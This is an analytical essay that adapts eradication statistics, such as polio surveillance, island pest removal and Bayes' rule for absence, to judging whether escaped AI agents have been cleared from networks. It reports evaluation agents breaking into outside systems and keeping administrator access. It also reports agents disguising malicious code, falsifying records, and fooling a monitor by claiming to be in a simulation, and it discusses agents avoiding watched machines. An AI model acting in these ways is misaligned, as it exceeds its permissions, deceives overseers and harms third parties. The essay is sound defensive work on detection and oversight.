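The Danish calculation used a method that Martin, Cameron and Greiner set out in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (2007). In practice, surveillance combines farmers' calls to vets, abattoir inspections and laboratory surveys, and most of it doesn't use random sampling. The method uses a *scenario tree* to estimate the sensitivity of each part anyway.

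The analyst assumes that the country is infected at the design prevalence, then lays out what has to happen for the authorities to find out. The early branches cover where the infection might be, such as the region or type of herd, and how likely each place is to be infected. Later branches cover the steps towards detection. Suppose a farmer has a 50 percent chance of noticing that a pig is sick, and then a 40 percent chance of calling a vet. The vet has an 80 percent chance of taking a sample, which has a 95 percent chance of testing positive. The chance of detecting that pig is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 15 percent.

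The analyst does this for every branch, combines the results for all the animals and herds in that part of the surveillance, and then combines the parts. If the same farmer's decision affects two parts, the analyst has to account for the dependence between them.

A good laboratory test contributes little if farmers rarely call the vet, as the tree shows. Alerts in a computer network likewise contribute little if staff don't act on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool and its responders both did their technical work, but on-call staff let the test run continue, and the agents kept their administrator access.

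The tree also gives extra credit for searching where infection is most likely. This is reasonable for pigs, because infected pigs don't avoid the herds that get blood tests. But an agent that knows which machines the defenders watch could choose others, and the extra credit would then be a mistake.

### The polio virus that surveillance missed in Nigeria

A scenario tree can include a place where nobody is looking only if the analyst knows about it and is honest about how likely the infection is to be there. Otherwise, a long run of negative results can badly mislead, as it did with polio in Nigeria.

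Health workers look for polio by testing stool samples from children who suddenly become paralysed. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread for some time without paralysing anyone. The World Health Organization (WHO) took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, when the country's last known case of wild polio dated from July 2014. In August 2016, after more than two years without a detection, WHO announced that the virus had paralysed two children in the north-eastern state of Borno.

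The armed group Boko Haram controlled parts of Borno, and health workers couldn't reach many of the children there. Genetic tests showed that the virus was most closely related to a strain last seen in Borno in 2011. It had circulated there undetected for about five years rather than coming back from abroad.

Testing more children in Lagos would not have helped find a virus surviving in areas that surveillance couldn't reach. Suppose surveillance was 99 percent sensitive in the accessible parts of the country and useless elsewhere. Its overall sensitivity would then depend on the chance that a surviving virus was in the inaccessible areas. If 5 percent of Nigerians lived in those areas, the chance was much higher than 5 percent, because vaccinators couldn't reach them either. If it was one half, the overall sensitivity was about 50 percent, and it would have stayed there however many years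 passed without a detection. Using the population share instead would have given about 94 percent.

Defenders of a network can easily end up in the same position, because the places they miss in a search are often ones they also missed in the cleanup. If a server is missing from the company's inventory, the staff who clean up after an agent will skip it, and so will the staff who search for surviving copies.

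### How complete the records of the OpenAI incident were

Public reports of agent incidents seldom include any measure of how good the search was, but Wijk and colleagues provide one. They randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted on OpenAI's main message board between 7 and 13 July, and tried to find where an agent wrote each one in the transcripts they had. From this they judged that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity. They estimated that the transcripts included a bit over 90 percent of the activity, because most were missing small pieces and some stopped early.

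This is a good check, and it took little work compared with the rest of the investigation, but a sample can miss things. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, the rule of three would still allow for about 3 percent of messages, or roughly 1,900 of the 63,000 that were not files, to have come from agents they had no transcript for. The sample was also drawn from the main board, so it doesn't cover what agents wrote elsewhere.

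The investigation also shows that defenders who search only for known signs of an attack could miss most of the agents connected with it. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of particular intrusion steps. For the last visit, it searched for any agent in the tests that had used the main board, and this produced 1,196.

Investigators can also miss evidence that is in their records. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to AI analysts, which they called "often-unreliable". One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. If the investigators had 90 percent of the activity and their analysts recognised 80 percent of the important events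 in it, they would have caught 72 percent of those events. Nobody has published the analysts' actual recognition rate, so the true number is unknown.

Having a second analyst check the first was of limited help. Both ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so their readings were far from independent. In one case, an agent tried to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the first analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

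Agents had also falsified parts of some of their records, so a sensitivity estimated from those records is probably too high.

### Anthropic's successive reviews

Anthropic searched its records several times in 2026, and the later searches found things the earlier ones had missed.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a reasonable way to find common problems, but it often misses rare ones. The incidents discovered later involved seven runs. A review of one transcript in ten would have had about a 52 percent chance of including at least one of those runs, and even then it could have failed to detect the incident.

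Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first full search. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access, and by the next day had identified the three break-ins that it disclosed that month. It managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

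The search missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the large volume of transcripts. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

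The July review could not have found the fourth incident, however carefully anyone read the runs, because the incident was outside the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. That figure measures how much Anthropic searched, but not whether it left out anything important. The review found three of the four incidents now known. Its true sensitivity may have been lower, since there may be other incidents that nobody has found yet.

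Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is a useful test, like finding the planted hawkweeds. But a search with a sensitivity of 47 percent would find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it started. And the automated scan had discarded 98 percent of the transcripts before Claude read any, so the result depends heavily on every serious incident leaving the kind of trace the scan looked for.

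In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Another kind was submitting sensitive forms on real websites. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified Philadelphia police on 7 October.

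These cases don't contradict the September result, which covered only incidents as severe as the first four. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. They also came partly from its staff's everyday use of Claude, while the transcripts it listed in September came mainly from testing and training. These differences in severity and scope most likely explain why the cases did not appear earlier. A search can be very good at finding break-ins and still miss a form that a model should not have submitted. But the October cases showed, within a month, that the September announcement could not be summarized as "Anthropic checked 481 million transcripts and found nothing else."

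### Detection chances that change with the agent

Pest controllers can measure how often a camera detects a rat and reuse the figure the next year, because rats don't change much. Hauser and colleagues warn that some of their methods may not suit short-lived insects, whose numbers can change during a study. Reusing a detection rate is harder with AI agents, because the chance of detecting one depends on which model it runs on and what it writes.

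Anthropic tested whether two of its monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. One is auto mode, a setting in its programming tool Claude Code, which checks each action before it happens and can block it. The other is an offline monitor, which reads the record later, including the model's written reasoning.

| Model in the incident | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
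|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked 7% of actions | Would have flagged the incident |

A company that measured auto mode's performance on Mythos 5 and assumed it would do as well on the research model would have been wrong by a factor of nine. Each figure comes from a single incident, so the task, rather than the model, may explain part of the difference. Anthropic suspects this happened with the research model, whose attack looked unusually like the exercise it was supposed to be doing.

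The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is a clear example of checks that were not independent. If the monitor had an independent 1 percent chance of flagging each action, it would be about 95 percent likely to flag at least one in a run of 300. Yet Anthropic expected it to miss the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this as a reason to permit the agent's actions. A hundred more monitors that accepted the same reasoning would probably have missed the incident too.

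When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose to about 50 percent. But hiding the reasoning everywhere would have made the monitor miss the research model's incident, which it caught only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was causing harm.

On this evidence, the two tools complement each other well. Auto mode would have stopped the attack that the offline monitor missed, and the offline monitor would have flagged the one that auto mode mostly let through. Three incidents are far too few to estimate the pair's combined sensitivity, since a pair that catches only 37 percent of incidents would catch all three about one time in 20. Anthropic had also already found these incidents by other means, and a test built from known incidents is less likely to include an agent that is good at avoiding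 searches.

An agent may also change its behaviour in response to the search. When auto mode blocked Mythos 5 in a small number of reruns, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again. It made only simple changes and did not attack auto mode itself, so auto mode would probably have kept working. A more resourceful model might find an action that auto mode allows, and the sensitivity measured on Mythos 5 would then be too high for that model.

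Defenders can still use the formulas if they treat the result as an upper limit and work out separately what happens if their detectors fail together. They also have to match the search method to what might be left. Another month of monitoring improves the chance of catching a running agent, but it won't find a stolen key that nobody is using. To deal with such a key, defenders have to search the stored data or replace the key.

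## Turning clean searches into a probability of absence

People waiting to reconnect their systems after a clean search want to know how likely it is that no agent remains. Eradication programmes use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate this from the search's sensitivity.

### Bayes' rule for a search that finds nothing

The rule needs only the sensitivity and the prior, the probability that the removal had already worked:

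probability of absence = prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × (1 − sensitivity))

Counting cases shows where the formula comes from. Take 100 networks with a prior probability of absence of 0.5, so that 50 are clean and 50 contain an intruder. A search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds the intruder in 45 networks and misses it in 5. The search therefore finds nothing in 55 networks, and 50 of them are clean, so the probability of absence is 50 out of 55, or 0.91. With a prior of 0.8, 80 networks are clean and the search misses the intruder in 2 of the other 20, so the probability of absence is 80 out of 82, or 0.98.

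| Prior | After a clean search, sensitivity 0.1 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After a weak search, the probability of absence depends almost entirely on the prior. A company that was 95 percent sure of its cleanup could run a search with 10 percent sensitivity and find nothing. It could then truthfully announce that it had searched the network and was 95.5 percent confident the agent was gone, even though the search had added only about half a percentage point.

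The formula assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. Pest controllers can nearly meet this assumption by checking every detection, since a clear photograph of a cat confirms that one is there. Security staff get many alerts and dismiss most of them, so the sensitivity estimate has to be lowered to account for the real ones they dismiss by mistake.

Defenders who search again can use the probability from the last search as the new prior. If the probability of absence starts at 0.5, five clean searches, each with a sensitivity of 0.5, raise it to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and then 0.97. This calculation holds only if each search has a fresh chance of finding what the earlier ones missed.

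Programmes also run the formula backwards to plan a search. The sensitivity they need is:

(target − prior) / (target × (1 − prior))

If the prior probability of absence is 0.9, a manager needs a clean search with a sensitivity of 0.53 to be 95 percent sure of absence, and one with a sensitivity of 0.91 to be 99 percent sure.

### Where the prior comes from

*Quantitative Decision Support for Eradication* (Gormley, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a guide for land managers, lists several ways to choose a prior. The simplest is to use the success rate of similar past programmes, so if 60 percent succeeded, the prior is 0.6. Managers can also simulate the planned trapping or poisoning many times and use the share of runs in which no animal survives. Or they can ask experts, preferably several, who may take the past record and the simulations into account.

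All of these can go wrong. Past attempts may not closely resemble the current one, and a simulation in which every animal eventually walks into a trap will overestimate the chance of catching animals that avoid traps. The experts who know a programme best are often the people who ran it, and they have some motive to believe it went well.

For a manager with no information, Gormley and colleagues recommend a spread of prior probabilities of absence between 0.1 and 0.9, centred on 0.5. This is sensible, but a manager can easily forget the spread and keep only the 0.5. After a clean search with a sensitivity of 0.9, a prior of 0.1 gives a probability of absence of 53 percent and a prior of 0.9 gives 99 percent, so reporting only the middle figure of 91 percent hides most of the uncertainty.

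A more thorough cleanup therefore needs less searching afterwards. Suppose the company that rebuilt every affected machine and replaced every password starts with a 0.9 prior probability that the agent is gone, and the company that deleted only the three accounts it knew about starts with 0.3. If both run a search with a sensitivity of 0.7 and find nothing, the first can be 97 percent confident and the second only 59 percent. To reach 95 percent, the first needs a search with a sensitivity of 0.53, while the second needs 0.98, which may be beyond any search it could run. The second company would probably do better to go back and rebuild the machines.

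### Targets and the rules of thumb they replace

Since certainty is impossible, somebody has to choose the probability of absence at which to stop. Gormley and colleagues call this essentially a management decision. New Zealand typically uses 95 percent when it declares an area's wildlife free of bovine tuberculosis. In theory, about one area in twenty that only just meets the target will still have the disease, and the programme will have to treat it again. The authorities accept this because reaching 99 percent everywhere would require a lot of expensive extra surveillance. (Some programmes derive the target from the costs of the two possible mistakes, which a later section explains.)

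Before these methods, programmes mostly waited. A common rule was to declare an animal pest eradicated after two years without a detection, and a weed after three to five. Weeds need longer partly because their seeds can lie in the soil for years.

These rules are simple and hard to manipulate, but they are based on elapsed time when they should be based on how much searching was done. If a programme's surveillance has a 90 percent chance of finding a survivor each year, two clean years have a combined sensitivity of 99 percent, and a prior probability of absence of 0.5 rises to 0.99. With a 20 percent chance each year, the combined sensitivity is 36 percent and the probability rises only to 0.61. The rule treats both programmes the same. A company that declares an agent gone after 30 days without an alert is using the same kind of rule.

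### Pigs and cats on two Californian islands

Feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, off the coast of Ventura, threatened an endangered fox and nine rare plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*, a two-year programme costing $5 million killed 5,036 pigs. That count alone can't show whether any pigs were left. The National Park Service and the Nature Conservancy kept monitoring the island after the last confirmed death, in 2006, and scientists announced success the following year.

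A falling catch is more informative. If trappers put in the same effort each week and catch fewer and fewer animals, they can estimate how many are left. In *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010) did this for another island, which belongs to the US Navy and covers about 5,900 hectares.

The conservation group Island Conservation started removing the cats in June 2009, mainly with leg-hold traps. By April 2010 it had removed 57, including 51 caught in traps, four credited to searches with dogs, and two that staff came across by chance. Ramsey and colleagues fitted a model to the weekly catches and the number of traps in use, and estimated that the island had started with 59 cats. They estimated that one to four remained, most likely one, with a 25 percent chance of at least two. Two cats actually remained, and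 the team removed both in June.

Cameras installed in December photographed a cat five times between January and April, although the traps had caught nothing since mid-November. Managers relying on the traps alone could have concluded that the cats were gone. Gormley and colleagues warn that the catch can fall to zero because the remaining animals avoid the traps, so programmes need a second detection method that works differently.

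After removing the last known cat, the managers wanted to be 95 percent sure that none were left. Ramsey and colleagues had asked Island Conservation's staff how likely success was, but their calculation used a prior that treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The table compares the searching they thought necessary with what the team did between late June and the end of August 2010.

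| | Needed for 95% | Needed for 99% | Actually done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking the island looking for fresh signs of cats | 45 km | 55 km | 270 km |
| Cameras (one camera for one night) | 277 | 427 | 3,294 |

The team found nothing. Under the model, the probability that a cat remained was less than 0.0003, and Ramsey and colleagues concluded that the managers should declare success.

The conclusion is very reasonable, but 0.0003 is too low to take literally. Ramsey and colleagues point out that staff had stopped searching for signs before the end of the removal, so the estimated detection rate may be too high for the last few wary cats. The camera estimate depended on all five photographs showing the same animal. If there was even a 2 percent chance that a surviving cat was one neither method could detect, then with a prior of 0.5, the probability that a cat remained could never fall below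 about 2 percent, however long the team searched. That is more than 60 times the published figure. Beyond a certain point, more searching lowers the calculated probability that a cat remains without making the conclusion much safer.

Ramsey and colleagues suggest releasing marked, sterilised cats to measure how well the cameras work.

If a follow-up search finds a survivor, the probability of absence before that search no longer matters, and the next step is to estimate how many remain. If the search had a one in three chance of finding each survivor and found two, that suggests there were about six. A security team that finds two forgotten accounts in such a search should look for about four more, rather than delete the two and treat the search as clean.

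### Rapid eradication assessment

Eradicating rats or mice from an island usually means dropping poisoned bait over the whole island. Unlike trapping, this gives managers no declining catch to analyse, so they have traditionally waited a year or two for any survivors to breed and become obvious. Rapid eradication assessment replaces most of that wait with a short, intensive search.

The analyst first runs a computer simulation that places a few survivors on a map of the island, lets them breed for the time since the baiting, and adds a grid of traps or other detectors. Repeating the simulation many times shows how often the detectors would find at least one animal, which is the sensitivity of the planned search. Staff then carry out the search, and if they find nothing, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of absence.

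Russell, Binnie and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing confirmation of invasive species eradication with rapid eradication assessment*, found that 15 to 20 nights of monitoring was best, and that waiting more than a year before starting made almost no difference. They applied the method to house mice on two Mexican islands and calculated that it would save managers at least 5 percent of their costs. Managers would also get their answer sooner. Russell and colleagues concede that the results depend heavily on the animals' biology, for which reliable field data are lacking.

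The original method assumed a single type of fixed detector. *Rapid eradication assessment (REA)* (Kim, Corson and colleagues, 2020) extended it to mixtures of detectors and to ones that move, and tried it on a rat that had reached Great Mercury Island in New Zealand. The island already had a permanent network of detectors, and staff added more around the place where the rat had arrived. A trained dog, which could go looking for the rat, improved the probability of absence more than the extra devices, which could only detect a rat that came to them.

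### Many clear zones and one clear region

A large programme can't treat a whole region at once, so it divides the region into zones, clears one, searches it, declares it free and moves its staff to the next. Reaching a 95 percent probability of absence in the last zone does not justify declaring the whole region free with 95 percent confidence.

It would be a bad mistake to conclude that every zone is free because each one has a 95 percent chance of being free. If each of ten zones has an independent 95 percent chance of being free, the chance that all ten are free is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. New Zealand's tuberculosis programme has roughly 700 zones. If every one of them were at exactly 95 percent, about 35 would still have the disease.

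Gormley and colleagues recommend a two-stage method that Anderson, a co-author of the guide, had developed with others. In the first stage, staff clear each zone and search it until they are confident enough to move on. In the second, they keep monitoring every zone they have declared free, usually by cheaper means such as reports from the public, and use the results to calculate the probability of absence for the whole region.

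The second stage can make a large difference. In the ten-zone example, suppose that later surveillance finds nothing and would have had a 90 percent chance of finding a survivor in any one zone. Each zone's probability of absence rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, and the chance that all ten are free rises from 60 to 95 percent.

Cheap surveillance can reach a 90 percent probability of absence because surviving animals multiply. One pregnant rat is hard to find, but after two years there may be hundreds of rats, and a farmer will notice them. The method accounts for this by assuming that the number of occupied places grows each year.

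The same arithmetic applies to an organisation that clears its offices or subsidiaries one at a time. The 60 percent figure assumes that the zones succeed or fail independently. If all ten offices had the same hidden flaw in their cleanup, they would tend to fail together. The chance that all were clean would then be closer to 95 percent, but any failure would tend to affect every office. Keeping the zones separate is a more serious difficulty. Pest managers make each zone several times larger than the area an animal roams, so that survivors in one zone rarely reinvade the next. An agent with a password that works in two offices can move between them in seconds, so the two are effectively one zone, and clearing them in turn may achieve nothing.

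### Silent polio and the three-year rule

Polio officials had to solve a similar problem, but they could not search for the virus directly. Because it can spread without paralysing anyone, they needed to know how many years without a paralysed patient would be enough to declare it gone.

Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of poliomyelitis*, answered this with computer simulations of a population of 200,000. In models of this kind, chance determines who infects whom and who becomes paralysed, so the virus dies out at a different time in each run. The analyst takes all the occasions when, say, two years have passed without a case of paralysis, and calculates the share in which the virus is still spreading.

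| Years without a paralysed patient | Probability that the virus is still spreading |
|---|---|
| 2 | As high as 38% |
| Just over 3 | 5% |
| 5 | Between 0.1% and 1% |

This calculation has no separate prior, because the simulation determines how often the virus dies out. If the analyst assumes vaccination is better than it is, the virus dies out too often in the model, and the years without cases look more reassuring than they should.

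The international polio programme used the three-year result in its first criteria for declaring a country free of the virus. But Eichner and Dietz had assumed that health workers would detect every paralysed patient. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (2015) replaced their simple population with models of real places. With perfect detection of paralysis, the time needed for 95 percent confidence ranged from six months to three years, depending on the place and the type of virus. It could be longer with imperfect detection. It was also longer where vaccination was almost good enough to stop the virus, because the virus could persist at a low level for years.

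Testing sewage can shorten the wait, since it detects infected people who have no symptoms. In 2013 Israel used sewage tests to find the virus spreading when there were no paralysed patients. But Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, found that a poorly vaccinated group that health workers have trouble reaching can extend the wait beyond three years, even if vaccination and surveillance are excellent everywhere else.

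### How the polio models did in Nigeria

Nigeria severely tested these models. The virus reappeared there in 2016 after two years without a detection, during which several teams had published probabilities of its absence.

One analysis used data up to March 2015 and put the probability that Nigeria was free of wild polio at 84 percent. The virus was still there, but this is only weak evidence against the model, since events with a probability of 16 percent happen fairly often. The team also predicted that if the virus was still there, surveillance would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding a case by the end of 2015. Surveillance found nothing until July 2016, which is much stronger evidence against the model and shows that it had overestimated the quality of surveillance.

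*A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* put the probability that the virus was gone from that state at 91 percent in October 2015. It treated that figure as an upper limit for all of Africa because every other Nigerian state had gone even longer without a reported case, which made Kano seem the most likely place for the virus to remain. But the virus was still circulating in Borno, which had gone longer without a reported case partly because health workers couldn't reach much of the state.

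Expert judgement did no better. According to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas (LGAs) of Borno*, many people in the programme had believed that the inaccessible communities were too small and scattered for the virus to keep circulating.

Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, examined whether a better method would have given better advice. They estimated the sensitivity of surveillance month by month in each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas, giving more weight to areas where the virus was more likely to be. For June 2016, after 23 months without a detection, they estimated an 85 percent probability (range 77 to 90 percent) that the country was free of the virus. For August 2020, when officials certified the country free of it, they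 estimated 98 percent.

A commission that insisted on 95 percent would have correctly kept looking in 2016 and correctly stopped in 2020. This is weak evidence for the method, because two outcomes are too few to show whether estimates of 85 percent are right 85 percent of the time, and Nightingale and colleagues knew both outcomes before they started. The 2016 figure is also barely different from the earlier model's 84 percent, so a firm target would have protected the commission about as well with the earlier model.

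### Applying the methods to agents

Bayes' rule applies to a network just as it does to an island, so anyone who accepts a prior and a sensitivity has to accept the probability of absence that follows from them. The difficulty is in the assumptions that eradication programmes use to estimate those two numbers.

The biggest difference is that rats breed and viruses spread, so a surviving population usually becomes easier to find, whereas a stolen key does not. The table shows how much this matters over four months of clean monitoring, assuming a prior of 0.5 and a monitor with a 10 percent chance each month of detecting any one survivor.

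| What survived | Sensitivity over four months | Probability of absence |
|---|---|---|
| One animal, with the number doubling each month | 79% | 83% |
| One foothold that stays in use but doesn't multiply | 34% | 60% |
| One unused key that the monitor can't detect | 0% | 50% |

A running agent may behave more like the animal. OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts on 20 July, and an agent that creates accounts at that rate gives defenders more to find. But an agent doesn't have to create accounts, and a defender who assumes growth will be overconfident if the agent has left only a key. The second stage of the zone method, the old habit of waiting two years, and the polio models all depend on survivors eventually producing detectable signs, and an unused key may never produce any.

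A foothold that survives a careful cleanup is also probably one that the defenders' tools are bad at finding. The last two cats on San Nicolas, for example, had avoided tens of thousands of trap-nights. If a company measures its sensitivity on ordinary intrusions and puts that number into the formula, the calculated probability of absence will be too high.

The prior is even harder to estimate. Pest managers can consult a database of more than 1,500 attempts to clear invasive species from islands, but there appears to be no public record of agent removals long enough to provide a success rate. Even if a company knew that three of its four earlier removals had worked, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 95 percent if it had no other information. After a clean search with a sensitivity of 0.8, the probability of absence would then be between 66 and 99 percent.

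A longer record would have problems too, because somebody would have to decide what counts as success. OpenAI's rebuild of 6 July seems to have removed every foothold on the package service, yet agents were using that service to reach the internet two days later. The rebuild would count as a success if the record tracks whether any foothold survived, but as a failure if it tracks whether agents could get back in. Failures that nobody notices would also go into the record as successes.

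Expert judgement and simulation can still be used, but the experts have seen few cases, and a simulated removal is only as realistic as its simulated agent. Apparently no one has published a calculation of the probability of absence for an AI agent in a real network. The pest and disease literature provides the formula and good evidence from San Nicolas and Nigeria of how it succeeds and fails, but not the values needed to apply it to agents. A defender who uses the formula today has to guess the prior, and should publish that guess with the result so that others can substitute their own.

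## Allowing for a return after the search

Once trappers had removed the last cat from San Nicolas Island, the sea kept others out. A search that found no cats in July was still good evidence in August, and each further search added to it. Gormley and colleagues write that an eradication can succeed only if managers prevent immigration, and that otherwise permanent control may be the better choice.

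Few computer networks are as isolated as an island, so an agent may be able to return after it has been removed. A clean search on 7 July provides no evidence about an agent that gets in on 8 July, and the older a search is, the more time an agent has had to return. Defenders who add up a year of clean searches as if all of them were recent will be overconfident that the agent is gone, even if every search was excellent.

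### The rule for discounting old searches

Veterinary authorities have the same difficulty, because infected animals cross borders. Martin, Cameron and Greiner addressed it in 2007 in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, which introduced scenario trees for surveillance. Their approach is now the reference method for estimating freedom from disease, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

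The method needs one more number, the *probability of introduction*, which is the chance that the intruder comes back during a given period. Before each new period, the analyst reduces the last probability of absence:

new prior = last probability of absence × (1 − probability of introduction)

The analyst then updates this prior with the result of the new search, using Bayes' rule as before. The multiplication makes sense because a territory is clear in the new period only if it was clear at the end of the last one and nothing has entered since.

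The table applies the rule to a series of clean searches, each with a sensitivity of 0.5. The starting prior is 0.5 and the probability of introduction is 0.05 per period. These numbers illustrate the published rule and are not estimates for AI agents. The last column shows the results of the same searches if nothing can return.

| Period | Prior for the period | After a clean search | After a clean search, if nothing can return |
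|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.918 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 0.946 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.999999 |

The possibility of a return makes little difference for the first few periods but a great deal by the tenth. The second ten clean searches raise the probability of absence by about a tenth of a percentage point, and a thousand more would not raise it to 0.95.

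### Why confidence levels off

Once the probability reaches 0.947 after a clean search, further clean searches don't raise it any higher. The 5 percent chance that something got in between searches lowers it to 0.900, and the next clean search brings it back to 0.947.

Once confidence has levelled off, about 72 percent of the remaining doubt comes from the chance that the agent got back in during the last two periods and has therefore escaped only one or two searches. The eighteen earlier searches provide no evidence against such a return because they came before it.

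If s is the sensitivity and i is the probability of introduction, the probability of absence levels off at:

(1 − i/s) / (1 − i)

A manual page on RDocumentation, a site for users of the statistical language R, gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.60 a year and a 0.02 probability of introduction. In that example, confidence levels off at 0.986.

To raise the limit, defenders have to make each search more sensitive or reduce the probability of introduction. In the worked run, raising the sensitivity of each search from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift the limit from 94.7 to 99.4 percent. Cutting the probability of introduction from 0.05 to 0.01 would lift it to 99.0 percent. Searching four times as often would lift it to 98.7 percent, because an intruder would have less time to get in between searches. This last figure assumes that each extra search has a fresh chance of finding what the others missed.

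The formula works only if the probability of introduction is lower than the sensitivity. If an intruder is more likely to get in during a period than the search is to find one, confidence eventually falls towards zero, even though every search finds nothing.

### Twenty clean years in Australia

*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) applied the rule to polio in Australia. In 2000, WHO had certified the region that includes Australia as free of polio. In 2007, a traveller brought the virus to Australia from Pakistan, the first recorded importation in 30 years.

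Using records from 2000 to 2005, Watkins and colleagues estimated that one month of testing paralysed children had an 8.2 percent chance of detecting the virus if it had infected one person in 100,000, and a 0.9 percent chance if it had infected one in a million. They started from a prior of 0.5 and based the probability of introduction on the single imported case in 360 months.

| Years of clean surveillance | Probability of freedom, looking for 1 infection in 100,000 people | Looking for 1 in a million |
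|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 56.5% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 61.9% |
| 20 | 97.8% | 69.3% |

In the first case, the second decade of clean results did not increase confidence, but better surveillance would have. If every Australian state had met WHO's targets for reporting and testing paralysed children, the monthly sensitivity would have been 23.8 percent, and confidence would have levelled off at 99.4 percent.

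The figures in the last column are very uncertain. Watkins and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. At the pessimistic end of the range (the 5th percentile), the probability of freedom fell from 49 percent after six months to 25 percent after 20 years. In runs like these, the chance of the virus arriving in a given month was close to or above the chance of surveillance detecting it, and confidence fell as the clean record grew longer.

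The probability of introduction was partly a judgement. To allow for infections without symptoms, Watkins and colleagues also considered the possibility that about 100 times as many infected travellers had arrived as anyone had detected, but they thought only one in 1,000 would start an outbreak in a well-vaccinated country. This second approach gave an average probability of 0.06 percent a month, compared with 0.28 percent for the first, and raised the five-year figure from 96.9 to 98.8 percent. The choice between the two estimates made fairly little difference because both were low.

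*Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* used the rule for a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. Nobody had fully studied the risk of introduction there, so the researchers assumed a moderate value of 1 percent a year and a high value of 5 percent. In March 2024 the disease appeared in Georgia again, eight years after the previous outbreak. One introduction every eight years is 12.5 percent a year, two and a half times the value they had first chosen as high. A single outbreak is weak evidence of the true rate, but it shows how easily a reasonable guess can be too low.

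### Imported polio in southern Africa

In August 2020 WHO certified its African region free of wild polio. In February 2022 Malawi announced that the virus had paralysed a young girl in Lilongwe, the capital, the previous November. Genetic tests linked the virus to a strain from Pakistan. Mozambique reported eight cases later that year.

WHO did not withdraw the certificate, because the virus had come from abroad. This was consistent, since officials had certified only that Africa's own wild virus was gone, which was still true. But a parent in Lilongwe who had heard that Africa was free of polio might reasonably have thought this included virus from abroad.

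The importation was also less surprising than it may seem. In their model of Nigeria, Nightingale and colleagues assumed that the virus had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of re-entering the country each month, because it remained endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. If each of the 47 countries in WHO's African region had faced the same chance independently, the virus would have had about a 50 percent chance of reaching at least one of them within 15 months of certification, which is roughly how long it took to arrive.

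### Measles status in the Americas

Measles officials go further and define elimination in a way that allows for returns. A country can have its elimination verified after 36 months without continuous local spread, if its surveillance would have detected any. It loses that status if a single chain of infection then continues for 12 months. Imported cases don't count against it as long as each chain ends sooner.

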